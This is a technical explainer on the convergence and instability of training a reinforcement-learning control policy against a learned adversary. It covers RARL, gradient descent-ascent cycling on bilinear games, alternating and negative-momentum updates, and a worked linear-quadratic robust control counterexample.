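# Convergence and instability when a reinforcement learning policy is trained against a learned adversary

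## What is protagonist-adversary training, and what would it mean for it to converge?

Protagonist-adversary training is a way to make a learned control policy robust, so that it keeps working when conditions differ from those in training. One policy, the protagonist, learns a task such as walking or balancing a pole. A second policy, the adversary, learns to disturb it. They take turns improving, each against the current version of the other. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known form of the scheme, usually abbreviated RARL. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes the scheme as the dominant approach to robust reinforcement learning and lists unstable optimization among its faults.

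### Policies, rewards and gradients

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to the field, describes an agent that observes the state of its environment at each time step, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that rates how good the current situation is. For a walking robot, the state might list joint angles and velocities, and the action might be a set of torques. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Many policies are stochastic, meaning that the network outputs a probability distribution and the agent draws its action from it. The return is the sum of rewards over a run, often with later rewards discounted, and training looks for parameters that maximise the expected return.

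Policy-gradient methods do this in small steps. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, runs the current policy once, adds up the rewards into a return G, and changes the parameters θ by

θ ← θ + η · G · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at time t, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the recorded action more probable. On the reading in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a positive return therefore makes the whole trajectory likelier and a negative one makes it less likely. Over many runs the steps add up to a climb in expected return, though each single step rests on a noisy estimate of the true gradient.

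### The adversary and its forces

Policies trained in a simulator often fail outside it because the real friction or mass differs slightly from the simulated value. Pinto and colleagues start from the idea, taken from robust control theory, that a modelling error acts on the system like an extra force. For example, higher friction than expected resembles a force at the contact points against the direction of motion. A policy that withstands every such force should also withstand the modelling error. There are too many possible forces to sample, so they train a second policy, the adversary, to find the damaging ones. The adversary has to keep learning because the first policy, the protagonist, could overfit to a fixed one.

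Their experiments use five simulated bodies, and the designer chooses where the adversary may push each one. On the inverted pendulum, a pole hinged to a cart, the adversary applies a two-dimensional force to the centre of the pole. On the half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, it pushes the torso and both feet. It pushes the swimmer at its centre, the one-legged hopper on its foot, and the walker on both feet. The learned attacks make physical sense. When the cart is still and the pole leans, the adversary pushes to increase the lean. When the cart moves fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel, so the cart has to speed up further or let the pole fall.

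The designer also caps the strength of the force. A cap of zero reduces the scheme to ordinary training. A very high cap lets the adversary make the task impossible, and Pinto and colleagues warn that large forces make learning unstable.

### The training loop

Both policies observe the same state and act at the same moment. If the environment returns a reward r, the protagonist receives r and the adversary receives −r. Starting from random parameters for both, training repeats these steps:

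1. Freeze the adversary. Run the two policies together to collect a batch of trajectories, keep the protagonist's actions and rewards, and use them to update the protagonist. Do this N₁ times, with fresh trajectories each time.
2. Freeze the protagonist at its new parameters. Collect trajectories in the same way, keep the adversary's actions and rewards, and update the adversary N₂ times.
3. Return to step 1.

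Pinto and colleagues describe the sequence as running until convergence, but their algorithm doesn't test for it. The algorithm stops after a preset number of rounds, 100 for the pendulum and 500 for the other bodies, and returns the latest parameters. Papers differ in which player they train first and which optimizer they use. In *UACER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start by training the adversary while the protagonist is frozen. Pinto and colleagues use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), while *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), another policy-gradient method.

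The loop does not specify the step counts N₁ and N₂ or the learning rate for each player. Much of the later theory depends on these four numbers, but Pinto and colleagues do not report the step counts they used. If both counts are large, each player nearly finishes learning against a frozen opponent before the opponent updates again. If N₁ is 1 and N₂ is large, the protagonist takes one small step at a time against an adversary that has nearly finished adapting to it. Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, find that in a simple linear system, large counts on both sides can make training fail, while single protagonist steps against a fully trained adversary converge from a suitable start. In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) give a convergence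 guarantee that depends on one player learning much more slowly than the other.

When each player takes one gradient step per turn, the loop becomes gradient descent-ascent, in which one player lowers a shared objective and the other raises it. The updates are alternating if the second player responds to the first player's new parameters, and simultaneous if both respond to the old ones. This choice can determine whether the players converge. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) constructs a small game in which one learning rule converges to equilibrium under alternating updates but stays away from it under simultaneous ones. The rule is a form of regret matching, a method used in poker programs, so the result does not transfer directly to policy gradients.

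### The game and its equilibria

Write J(θ, φ) for the protagonist's expected return when the protagonist has parameters θ and the adversary has parameters φ. The aim of the training is then

max over θ of ( min over φ of J(θ, φ) ).

For each θ, the inner minimum is the worst that any adversary can do to that protagonist, and the outer maximum selects the protagonist whose worst case is best. The loop takes some steps towards the inner minimum and then updates θ, without ever computing the minimum itself.

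The setting is a zero-sum Markov game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and the two actions, and a reward that one player gains and the other loses. When one player's policy is held fixed, it becomes part of the environment, and the other player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so any standard optimizer can train that player.

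A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against a fixed opponent. A saddle point, or pure Nash equilibrium, is a pair (θ\*, φ\*) in which each policy is a best response to the other:

J(θ, φ\*) ≤ J(θ\*, φ\*) ≤ J(θ\*, φ) for all θ and φ.

At a saddle point, neither player gains by changing its own policy alone, and it makes no difference whether the maximum or the minimum comes first. Pinto and colleagues state this equality for their game, but the classical guarantee is narrower. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) states that an equilibrium exists when there are finitely many states and actions and each player may randomize freely over its actions in every state. A robot has continuous states and actions, and its training searches over the weights of one network rather than over all policies, so the guarantee does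 not automatically carry over. An equilibrium in which players draw their actions, or whole policies, from probability distributions is called a mixed Nash equilibrium.

Gradient methods look for a stationary point, where the gradients of J with respect to θ and φ are both zero. When J is smooth and the parameters are unrestricted, every saddle point is stationary, but not all stationary points are saddle points.

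Control theory uses costs instead of rewards, so in the control examples the protagonist minimizes and the adversary maximizes. The protagonist has a matrix of gains K, the adversary has gains L, and the cost is C(K, L). The saddle-point condition is therefore C(K\*, L) ≤ C(K\*, L\*) ≤ C(K, L\*). In the rest of this report, the protagonist maximizes reward.

### Measuring the distance to equilibrium

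The standard yardstick is the duality gap:

Gap(θ, φ) = max over θ′ of J(θ′, φ) − min over φ′ of J(θ, φ′).

This is the sum of what the protagonist and the adversary could each gain by switching to a best response. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium.

In a toy game, a robot braces for a shove from the left or the right, and an adversary chooses which side to shove from. The robot earns 1 if it braces for the correct side and −1 if not, and the adversary earns the opposite. Suppose the players take turns switching to their best responses. If both start on the left, the adversary switches to the right, the robot follows, the adversary switches back, and the robot follows again. After these four switches, both are where they began. The gap is 2 at every stage, because the losing player could turn its −1 into a 1 and the other has nothing to gain. The strategies in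 play therefore never get closer to equilibrium. But over the full round each player uses each side half the time, and this average pair of strategies is the mixed equilibrium, with a gap of 0.

Average-iterate convergence means that the gap of the averaged strategies goes to zero, while last-iterate convergence means that the gap of the current strategies does. RARL needs last-iterate convergence because it outputs the latest protagonist, and Zhang points out that guarantees for averages do not extend to the policies actually played. Averaging is also awkward with neural networks, because averaging two networks' weights does not average their behaviour. One would instead have to store past policies and draw one at random for each run. The theory behind averaging also assumes that J is concave in the protagonist's parameters and convex in the adversary's, and Daskalakis and colleagues caution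 that averaging may fail altogether outside that case.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that the gap can shrink to zero while the policies keep drifting among several equilibria. This does little harm to robustness, because all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value.

Computing the gap exactly requires two best responses. For neural networks, this means two more training runs, neither of which is guaranteed to find the optimum. Pinto and colleagues in effect do half of this calculation in one of their robustness tests, where they freeze the trained protagonist, train a new adversary against it and record the reward. The new adversary may miss the worst attack, so the test can make a protagonist look more robust than it is.

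### Why there is no single objective to descend

In ordinary training, if the steps are small enough and the noise is negligible, every step up the gradient raises the objective J, so training cannot return to an earlier point, where J was lower. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) summarizes the theory for a single network as showing that stochastic gradient descent converges to stationary points and avoids the spurious ones.

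The protagonist's steps raise J and the adversary's steps lower it, so J is not a single objective that both players climb. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) explains that, in general, the joint update is not the gradient of any function. In a zero-sum game, the joint update moves θ along ∂J/∂θ and φ along −∂J/∂φ. If both were derivatives of one function F, the mixed second derivative of F would be the same in either order. But it is ∂²J/∂θ∂φ when computed from the protagonist's half and −∂²J/∂θ∂φ when computed from the adversary's. These are equal only if both are zero, in which case neither player's parameters affect the other's gradient and there is no contest. Unequal learning rates rescale the two terms but leave their signs opposed. Training may still converge without such an F, but we can't prove it by arguing that the updates climb a single function.

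In practice, the protagonist's return is hard to interpret during training. It can rise because the protagonist improved or because the adversary got worse, and it can stay flat at an equilibrium or while both policies are still changing in ways that offset each other.

### Three ways to fail

In the bracing game, training fails by cycling. The parameters stay within bounds but keep moving, the players keep returning to the same situations, and the gap never goes to zero. An average over the cycle may still be useful.

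Divergence is worse, because the parameters or the cost grow without limit and averaging does not help. In a control problem, the two policies together can make the physical system unstable, so that its state grows at every step. Zhang and colleagues stress that the cost is then no longer well defined and learning cannot continue.

Training can also settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. Both gradients vanish and the learning curve goes flat, as they would at a saddle point, but the gap is positive. For example, a walker may have learned the best possible shuffle when a longer stride would earn more against the same pushes, but small changes to its parameters don't reveal the better gait. Single-network training has such local optima too, and engineers often accept them. In games, the adversary can also get stuck at a weak attack, which makes the protagonist look robust even though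 a stronger attack may exist.

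## Why do gradient updates go round in circles even in the simplest game?

The players in the bracing game cycle because every best response jumps to an extreme. One might expect small gradient steps to settle down instead, but they fail even in a game where each player controls a single number. The protagonist chooses x, the adversary chooses y, and the cost is

f(x, y) = xy.

As in the control examples, the protagonist tries to minimize the cost and the adversary tries to maximize it. The game is bilinear, meaning that the cost is linear in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x. Its only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player can change the cost alone because a product is zero whenever one factor is zero. Anywhere else, at least one player can gain without limit by moving far enough.

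### The circular orbit

The gradient of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both players follow their gradients continuously, the protagonist downhill and the adversary uphill, then

dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x.

The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so the point (x, y) moves in a circle around the equilibrium and returns to its starting point every 2π units of time. If x starts positive and y starts at zero, the adversary raises y because x is positive. The positive y makes x fall past zero, and once x is negative the adversary lowers y. Each player moves in the direction that helps it against the opponent's current position, but their combined motion is always at right angles to the line towards the equilibrium.

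### Simultaneous steps spiral outwards

A computer takes steps of finite size. With learning rate η and simultaneous updates, the new values are x − ηy and y + ηx. When we square and add them, the cross terms cancel:

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Each step thus multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). For η = 0.1, the distance grows by only about half a percent per step, but after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far away as at the start. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains that the distance grows because each step moves along a tangent to the circle and so ends outside it.

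A smaller learning rate slows the spiral without reversing it. At η = 0.1 a lap takes about 63 steps and ends 37% farther out, while at η = 0.01 it takes about 628 steps and ends 3% farther out. In *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, Shugart and Altschuler (2025) prove that no schedule of non-negative learning rates makes gradient descent-ascent converge on any unconstrained bilinear game, even if the rates shrink over time or differ between the players.

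### Alternating steps stay on an ellipse

Now let the adversary respond to the protagonist's new value. The updates become x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx′, and they leave the quantity x² − ηxy + y² unchanged. To check this, substitute the adversary's update and then the protagonist's:

x′² − ηx′y′ + y′² = x′² + y′(y′ − ηx′) = x′² + y′y = x′(x′ + ηy) + y² = x′x + y² = x² − ηxy + y².

For η below 2, the points with a given value of this quantity form an ellipse around the equilibrium. The players can neither escape from it nor reach its centre. With η = 0.1 their distance from equilibrium stays within about 5% of its starting value forever. The unrealistically large rate η = 1 makes both behaviours easy to follow by hand:

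| Step | Simultaneous (x, y) | Alternating (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−2, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (−4, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| 5 | (−4, −4) | (0, −1) |
| 6 | (0, −8) | (1, 0) |

Bailey and colleagues prove the same for unconstrained bilinear games with any number of variables, as long as the learning rates are not too large for the payoff matrix. Unequal rates only change the shape of the ellipse. Bailey and colleagues also show that alternating updates preserve volume. If we start the game from every point in a small patch, each half-step slides the points past one another without changing the patch's area, so the patch can't shrink onto the equilibrium. A simultaneous step multiplies the area by 1 + η². Physicists use the same alternating scheme to simulate planetary orbits because it approximately preserves energy.

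### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. The bracing game has the same payoffs. Let x be the robot's probability of bracing right minus its probability of bracing left, and let y be the adversary's probability of shoving left minus its probability of shoving right. The robot's expected loss is then xy, so this is the game f = xy with x and y limited to values between −1 and 1.

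A best response doesn't depend on how close the players already are to equilibrium. If y is 0.001, the robot's best response is x = −1, which means always bracing left, and from there the four switches of the bracing game repeat forever. Daskalakis and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Condon showing that repeated mutual best responses can also cycle in games with many states, even when only one player acts in each state and both have exact information about the game.

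The limits on x and y stop simultaneous gradient steps from spiralling outwards forever, but as Shugart and Altschuler point out, the players keep cycling inside the square. Alternating steps are more stable. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) ran them on rock-paper-scissors in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*. The orbit at first hit the boundary of the strategy space, losing some energy each time, then settled into a cycle that no longer touched the boundary.

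### Recurrence under other learning rules

Changing the learning rule does not necessarily remove the cycles. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) study a family of learning rules called "follow the regularized leader" in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*. Each player keeps a running score of what every action would have earned so far, then plays the mix of actions that maximizes expected score minus a penalty (the regularizer). The penalty usually favours spreading probability over all actions. One choice of penalty gives multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm for learning in games, and another gives a form of projected gradient ascent.

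One theorem on continuous-time learning covers two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions and an interior equilibrium, in which every action has positive probability, as in matching pennies. From almost every starting point, the players' strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. This property, called Poincaré recurrence, rules out convergence except from a negligible set of starting points.

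The proof generalizes what happens on the circle. A player's scores change at a rate that depends only on the opponent's strategy, so the flow of score differences preserves volume. A conserved quantity, analogous to x² + y², keeps those differences bounded. Together, these two properties make the flow recurrent, by Poincaré's recurrence theorem. The result holds even if the two players use different regularizers.

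If there is no interior equilibrium, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and keep shifting among the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that the strategies can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure. This rules out convergence when a robot's adversary must randomize its actions, because the equilibrium is then mixed.

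These updates behave better in continuous time than in discrete steps. Bailey and colleagues report earlier proofs that when players update simultaneously with steps of finite size, rules in this family move away from an interior equilibrium, and small differences in the starting point can grow exponentially.

### Why averages converge, and why networks are different

In the table above, the six distinct points of the alternating orbit average to (0, 0), which is the equilibrium. This follows from the update rule. Each step changes y by η times the new x, so after T steps

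average of x = (y_T − y₀) / (ηT).

Under alternating updates, the iterates cycle and y stays bounded, so the average of x shrinks in proportion to 1/T. By the same argument, so does the average of y. Under simultaneous updates with a fixed η, the iterates spiral outward and y_T grows exponentially, so the average of x diverges too.

The general argument uses regret, which is the amount by which a player's best single strategy in hindsight would have beaten its actual play. Write x̄ and ȳ for the averages over T rounds. If f is convex in x and concave in y, then

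Gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ (protagonist's total regret + adversary's total regret) / T.

The gap of the average strategies goes to zero whenever both players' regrets grow more slowly than T, even if the current strategies keep moving. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that we can infer little about the current strategies from low regret, since play in their continuous-time model is recurrent even though total regret stays bounded.

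The argument uses convexity only once, to show that against any fixed y, the loss of the average x̄ is at most the average loss of the individual x values. This may not hold for the weights of a neural network. Suppose a policy multiplies the state s by two weights, u and v, so that its action is uvs. If training alternated between the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the policy's action would always be s, but with the average weights, (0, 0), its action would always be 0.

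Small problems without neural networks have the same difficulty. Daskalakis and colleagues note that the objective in a Markov game is neither convex nor concave, even when the parameters are the action probabilities in each state.

Where the averages converge, alternating updates make them converge faster. Nan and colleagues prove that in a matrix game with an interior equilibrium, the gap of the averages falls in proportion to 1/T if the learning rate is small enough. For matching pennies, a rate of 1/4 is small enough and gives a bound of 44/T, so 4,400 rounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.01. The known guarantee for simultaneous updates falls only as 1/√T, and a computer search over worst cases suggests that they can't do better. In games without an interior equilibrium, the faster rate has been proved only for starting points close to equilibrium. The current strategies may keep cycling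 in either case.

### When alternation speeds up convergence

Gradient descent-ascent converges if each player is also penalised for extreme choices. Adding (μ/2)x² − (μ/2)y² to the objective, with μ = 0.01, pulls both players weakly towards zero and damps the orbit. Simultaneous updates need a tiny learning rate η, or their outward spiral overwhelms this pull. At the best rate, about 0.01, they close only 0.005% of the distance to equilibrium per step. Alternating updates don't spiral outward, and at η = 1 they close 1% per step on average, about 200 times as much.

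Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, prove that the advantage of alternating updates is general. They assume that the cost is strongly convex-strongly concave, meaning that it curves upwards in x and downwards in y by at least a fixed amount μ everywhere, and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most L. To come within a distance ε of equilibrium, simultaneous updates need on the order of κ² log(1/ε) steps in the worst case, where κ = L/μ is the condition number, while on the order of κ^1.5 log(1/ε) steps are enough for alternating updates. In a finer analysis, they attribute the difference to the interaction between the players. If each player's own curvature dominates, the two schemes perform alike.

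In the hardest of their test games, with 100 variables per player, simultaneous updates took about 417,000 gradient computations and alternating updates took 777. They also trained generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. On pictures of bedrooms, alternating updates lowered a standard error score for the images from 131 to 9. This is evidence that alternating updates can also help when training neural networks, but it doesn't show that they help when training control policies.

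### Making the bilinear game converge

Without the extra curvature, alternating updates only make the players orbit instead of spiralling outwards. Lee and colleagues let the adversary respond to a point beyond the protagonist's new position. The adversary's update uses x + γ(x′ − x), where x is the protagonist's old position and x′ is its new one. Updates are simultaneous when γ = 0 and alternating when γ = 1. On f = xy with step size η, each round multiplies the area of a patch of starting points by 1 + (1 − γ)η². The patch therefore shrinks when γ is above 1, and for small η the players spiral inwards. Optimistic and extragradient updates, which also look ahead, converge on this game too.

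Shugart and Altschuler keep the original simultaneous updates and make some of the learning rates negative. In the first step of a pair, the protagonist moves by its usual rule with rate h while the adversary moves backwards, against its own interest. In the next step they swap roles. On f = xy the movements along the circle cancel, and the pair of steps takes (x, y) to

((1 − h²)x, (1 − h²)y).

With h = 0.1, the players have covered more than 99% of the distance to equilibrium after 1,000 steps. In bilinear games, two such steps amount to one step of gradient descent on the squared size of the gradient, so the players in effect cooperate to shrink their gradients to zero. This is safe in an unconstrained convex-concave game, where the gradients vanish only at equilibria, but in a nonconvex problem they can also vanish elsewhere. The best schedule for bilinear games also requires bounds on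 the singular values of the payoff matrix, which measure how strongly the players' variables interact. For general convex-concave games, Shugart and Altschuler use a different schedule that randomly chooses which player steps backwards and moves each player forwards overall.

Momentum, a more familiar tool, adds a fraction β of a player's previous step to its next one. According to *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025), practitioners use it extensively in min-max games through optimizers such as Adam. In ordinary training, β is positive and speeds up progress, but on f = xy no positive β makes simultaneous updates converge. A negative β subtracts part of the previous step, which damps the rotation. Gidel and colleagues showed in 2019 that negative momentum brings bilinear games to equilibrium, provided the players take turns updating.

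Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026), in *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization*, extended the guarantee to all smooth convex-concave games that have an equilibrium. They use a learning rate of 1/(5L) and β = −1/2. On f = xy, where L = 1, these settings shrink the distance to equilibrium by about 0.6% per step in the long run, whereas plain simultaneous updates at the same learning rate increase it by 2%. The number of steps that each method needs, up to a constant factor, is:

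| Method | Bilinear | Smooth convex-concave | Smooth strongly convex-strongly concave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | may never converge | may never converge | κ² log(1/ε) |
| Alternating | may never converge | may never converge | κ^1.5 log(1/ε) |
| Negative step sizes | √κ log(1/ε) | 1/ε | κ log(1/ε) |
| Alternating with negative momentum | κ log(1/ε) | 1/ε | κ log(1/ε) |

In the bilinear column, κ is the squared ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value of the payoff matrix. In the middle column, ε is the target for the squared size of the gradient instead of the distance to equilibrium. The middle column's results bound an average over the whole run, so they cover the best pair of strategies or one drawn at random, but not necessarily the last pair, which RARL keeps. The theorems for negative step sizes and negative momentum also assume exact gradients and unrestricted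 variables. Policy-gradient training uses noisy gradient estimates for a nonconvex objective, so none of these rates applies to a neural-network protagonist without further proof.

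## How can training against an adversary destabilize a linear system?

In the game f = xy, the cost is defined at every step even if the players spiral outwards. In a control problem, however, the state of the system can grow without limit. Zhang and colleagues show that this happens even in the simplest setting of robust control, with exact gradients and starting points that look sensible.

### The linear-quadratic game

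The state x lists quantities such as position and velocity, measured as deviations from a target. It evolves as

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Cwₜ,

where u is the protagonist's control, w is the adversary's disturbance, and A, B and C are fixed matrices. Each step costs

xᵀQx + uᵀRu u − wᵀRw w.

The protagonist tries to minimize the sum of these costs over an infinitely long run, and the adversary tries to maximize it. The first term penalizes being off target, and the second penalizes control effort. The third term penalizes the adversary for the force it applies, and it has a minus sign because the adversary is penalized by lowering the cost. The matrix Rw limits the adversary in roughly the same way as the cap on forces in RARL, since a large Rw penalizes strong disturbances too heavily for the adversary to benefit from them.

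Both players use linear policies, u = −Kx and w = −Lx. Under standard assumptions, the game has a saddle point of this form. The state then follows xₜ₊₁ = (A − BK − CL)xₜ. The pair (K, L) is stable if all eigenvalues of A − BK − CL are smaller than 1 in absolute value, in which case the state converges to zero from every starting point. A gain K is stabilizing if the eigenvalues of A − BK meet the same condition, which means that the protagonist can stabilize the system when there is no disturbance.

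### A system with one state variable

Zhang and colleagues' two counterexamples use the same system, which is small enough to solve by hand. Its parameters are A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = Ru = 1 and Rw = 2.0736. The state therefore follows

xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ, with a = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L.

Without any control, the state grows by a factor of 2.7 per step. A negative K or L reduces this growth, and a positive L increases it.

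Each step costs (1 + K² − 2.0736L²)x², and x² changes by a factor of a² per step. If |a| is below 1, the costs form a geometric series with the sum P x₀², where x₀ is the starting state and

P = (1 + K² − 2.0736L²) / (1 − a²).

In larger systems P is a matrix, and it solves a linear equation known as the Lyapunov equation.

When L = 0, the system is stable for K between −8.22 and −3.78, where |2.7 + 0.45K| < 1. The equilibrium is K = −5.4957 and L = 0.8834, which gives a = 0.36 and P = 33.97. We can check this by changing one gain at a time. Changing L to 0.8 or 1.0 lowers P to 33.96 or 33.95, which is worse for the adversary. Changing K to −5.4 or −5.6 raises P to 34.06 or 34.07, which is worse for the protagonist.

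### Why the cost does not warn of instability

Without an adversary, this is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in control theory. Its cost is P = (1 + K²)/(1 − a²). The numerator is always positive, so P goes to infinity as K approaches either end of the stabilizing range, which makes the cost coercive. The survey *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (2022) describes such a cost as a barrier that keeps the controller stabilizing as long as reasonably small steps keep lowering the cost.

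The adversary's penalty removes this protection because it can make the numerator zero or negative. With K = −4.6 and L = 3.269, a is 1.12, so the state grows by 12% at every step. But 1 + K² and 2.0736L² are both 22.16, so every step has zero cost, however large the state becomes. The total cost of this unstable pair is therefore zero, which is better for the protagonist than the equilibrium's 33.97.

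Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi (2019) explain in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* that, in general, the cost stays finite if the parts of the motion that don't die out contribute nothing to it. They conclude that the cost no longer indicates whether the system is stable. With one state variable, a finite cost for a growing state requires an exact cancellation, which is unlikely by chance. A negative numerator is much more common, and for an unstable pair it makes the cost minus infinity, the best possible result for a protagonist trained only to minimize cost.

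### A stabilizing start with no worst disturbance

Suppose training starts from K = −4.6 and L = 0. This looks safe, since a is 0.63 and the state shrinks by 37% per step. RARL now freezes the protagonist and improves the adversary. The following values of P show what the adversary gains as it raises L:

| L | a | 1 + K² − 2.0736L² | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 22.16 | 36.7 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 20.09 | 51.3 |
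| 2 | 0.93 | 13.87 | 103 |
| 2.4 | 0.99 | 10.22 | 513 |
| 2.46 | 0.999 | 9.61 | 4,808 |

Raising L increases the adversary's penalty but also makes the state decay more slowly, and the second effect is larger. At L = 2.467 the state stops shrinking. Each step then adds about 9.5x² to the protagonist's loss, so the total grows without limit. The adversary therefore has no best response, and every improvement it makes brings the system closer to instability.

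Zhang and colleagues ran this case with natural policy gradient, which here divides the ordinary gradient by the sum of x² over the run. The adversary's gain went straight into the unstable region, even with a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰. A smaller rate only delays the crossing, because the gradient never vanishes along the way.

A program may not detect that the system has become unstable. At L = 2.5, a is 1.005 and the true cost is infinite, but the formula for P still returns −918, which would look like a very good result for the protagonist if taken at face value.

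The Riccati equation gives the same answer without a search over L. Write a₀ = 2.7 + 0.45K for the growth factor when there is no disturbance. If the adversary has a best response to K, the resulting P must satisfy

P = 1 + K² + a₀² · P Rw / (Rw − C²P), with Rw − C²P > 0.

The first part of the right-hand side is the cost of the current step, and the second is the cost of all later steps after the adversary has chosen its best push. The side condition means that pushing slightly harder increases the adversary's penalty more than it increases later costs. Without this condition, the adversary would do best by pushing infinitely hard.

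Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation in P:

0.0225P² − [2.0736(1 − a₀²) + 0.0225(1 + K²)]P + 2.0736(1 + K²) = 0.

For K = −4.6, the equation becomes 0.0225P² − 1.749P + 45.95 = 0. Its discriminant is 3.06 − 4.14 = −1.08, so it has no real root and the adversary's problem has no solution.

### The robust stability condition

Zhang and colleagues call K robustly stabilizing if it is stabilizing and the Riccati equation has a solution P ≥ 0 that meets the side condition. The adversary then has a best response, and the system remains stable under that response.

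For the one-variable system, we can turn this into a test on K alone. The weakest disturbance that stops the state from shrinking has |L| = (1 − |a₀|)/0.15. At that point the adversary collects 1 + K² per step for each unit of x² and pays 2.0736L². If it collects more than it pays, it can raise the total cost without limit, as it does at K = −4.6. To prevent this, the payment has to be larger:

1 + K² < 2.0736(1 − |a₀|)² / 0.0225.

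Since √2.0736 = 1.44 and 0.15/1.44 = 0.1042, taking square roots gives

0.1042 √(1 + K²) < 1 − |2.7 + 0.45K|.

Passing this test is also enough, which follows from the quadratic. The quadratic has real roots when |1 − 0.1042√(1 + K²)| ≥ |a₀|, and the side condition rules out values of 0.1042√(1 + K²) above 1. Together, these conditions are equivalent to the test above, except when the two sides are equal.

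The test holds for K between about −6.66 and −4.95, which is less than two fifths of the stabilizing range. Five gains show how it works:

| K | 0.1042√(1 + K²) | 1 − \|a₀\| | Ratio | Robustly stabilizing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.490 | 0.370 | 1.33 | no |
| −5.4957 (equilibrium) | 0.582 | 0.773 | 0.75 | yes |
| −6 | 0.634 | 1.000 | 0.63 | yes |
| −6.6 | 0.695 | 0.730 | 0.95 | yes |
| −7 | 0.737 | 0.550 | 1.34 | no |

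A gain can fail by braking too little, so that the effect of a steady push accumulates, or by braking too much, so that the state overshoots and changes sign at every step. The range of gains that pass also depends on Rw, and is empty if Rw is too small.

Lowering the worst-case cost does not guarantee that K stays in this smaller range either. At K = −6.6, the adversary's best response gives P = 54.1. As K approaches −4.95 from inside the range, the worst case approaches only 48.4, and just beyond the boundary it is infinite. A protagonist at −6.6 could therefore lower its worst-case cost by jumping almost to the boundary. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, prove that a cost that stays finite as K approaches the boundary is typical of a closely related class of robust control problems. They attribute this to the equation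 used to evaluate a fixed K. In LQR the equation is linear in P, and its solution grows without limit at the boundary. In the robust problem it is a Riccati equation, which can stop having a solution while P is still finite, much as x² − 2x + c = 0 has the root 1 at c = 1 and no real root for larger c.

### The H-infinity norm

The ratio in the table is the H-infinity norm of the closed-loop system, a standard measure of how strongly a controlled system amplifies disturbances. The system starts at x = 0 and receives a sequence of disturbances w. The output size is the square root of the sum of xᵀQx + uᵀRu u over the run, and the input size is the square root of the sum of wᵀRw w. The H-infinity norm is the largest ratio of output size to input size that any disturbance can produce or approach.

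In a linear system it is enough to try disturbances that oscillate at a single frequency. At frequency θ, the one-variable system amplifies them by

0.1042 √(1 + K²) / |e^{iθ} − a₀|.

The denominator is at least 1 − |a₀|. It equals this value for a constant push if a₀ is positive, and for a push that reverses at every step if a₀ is negative. The norm is therefore 0.1042√(1 + K²)/(1 − |a₀|), and K is robustly stabilizing exactly when the norm is below 1.

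At K = −4.6, a constant push of w = 0.694 gives the adversary a penalty of 2.0736 × 0.694² = 1 per step. The state settles at a magnitude of 0.15 × 0.694/0.37 = 0.281, where each step's decay balances the push. The protagonist then loses 22.16 × 0.281² = 1.76 per step, so the adversary gains a net 0.76 per step indefinitely. It can multiply this gain by pushing harder. The square root of 1.76 is 1.33, the norm in the table.

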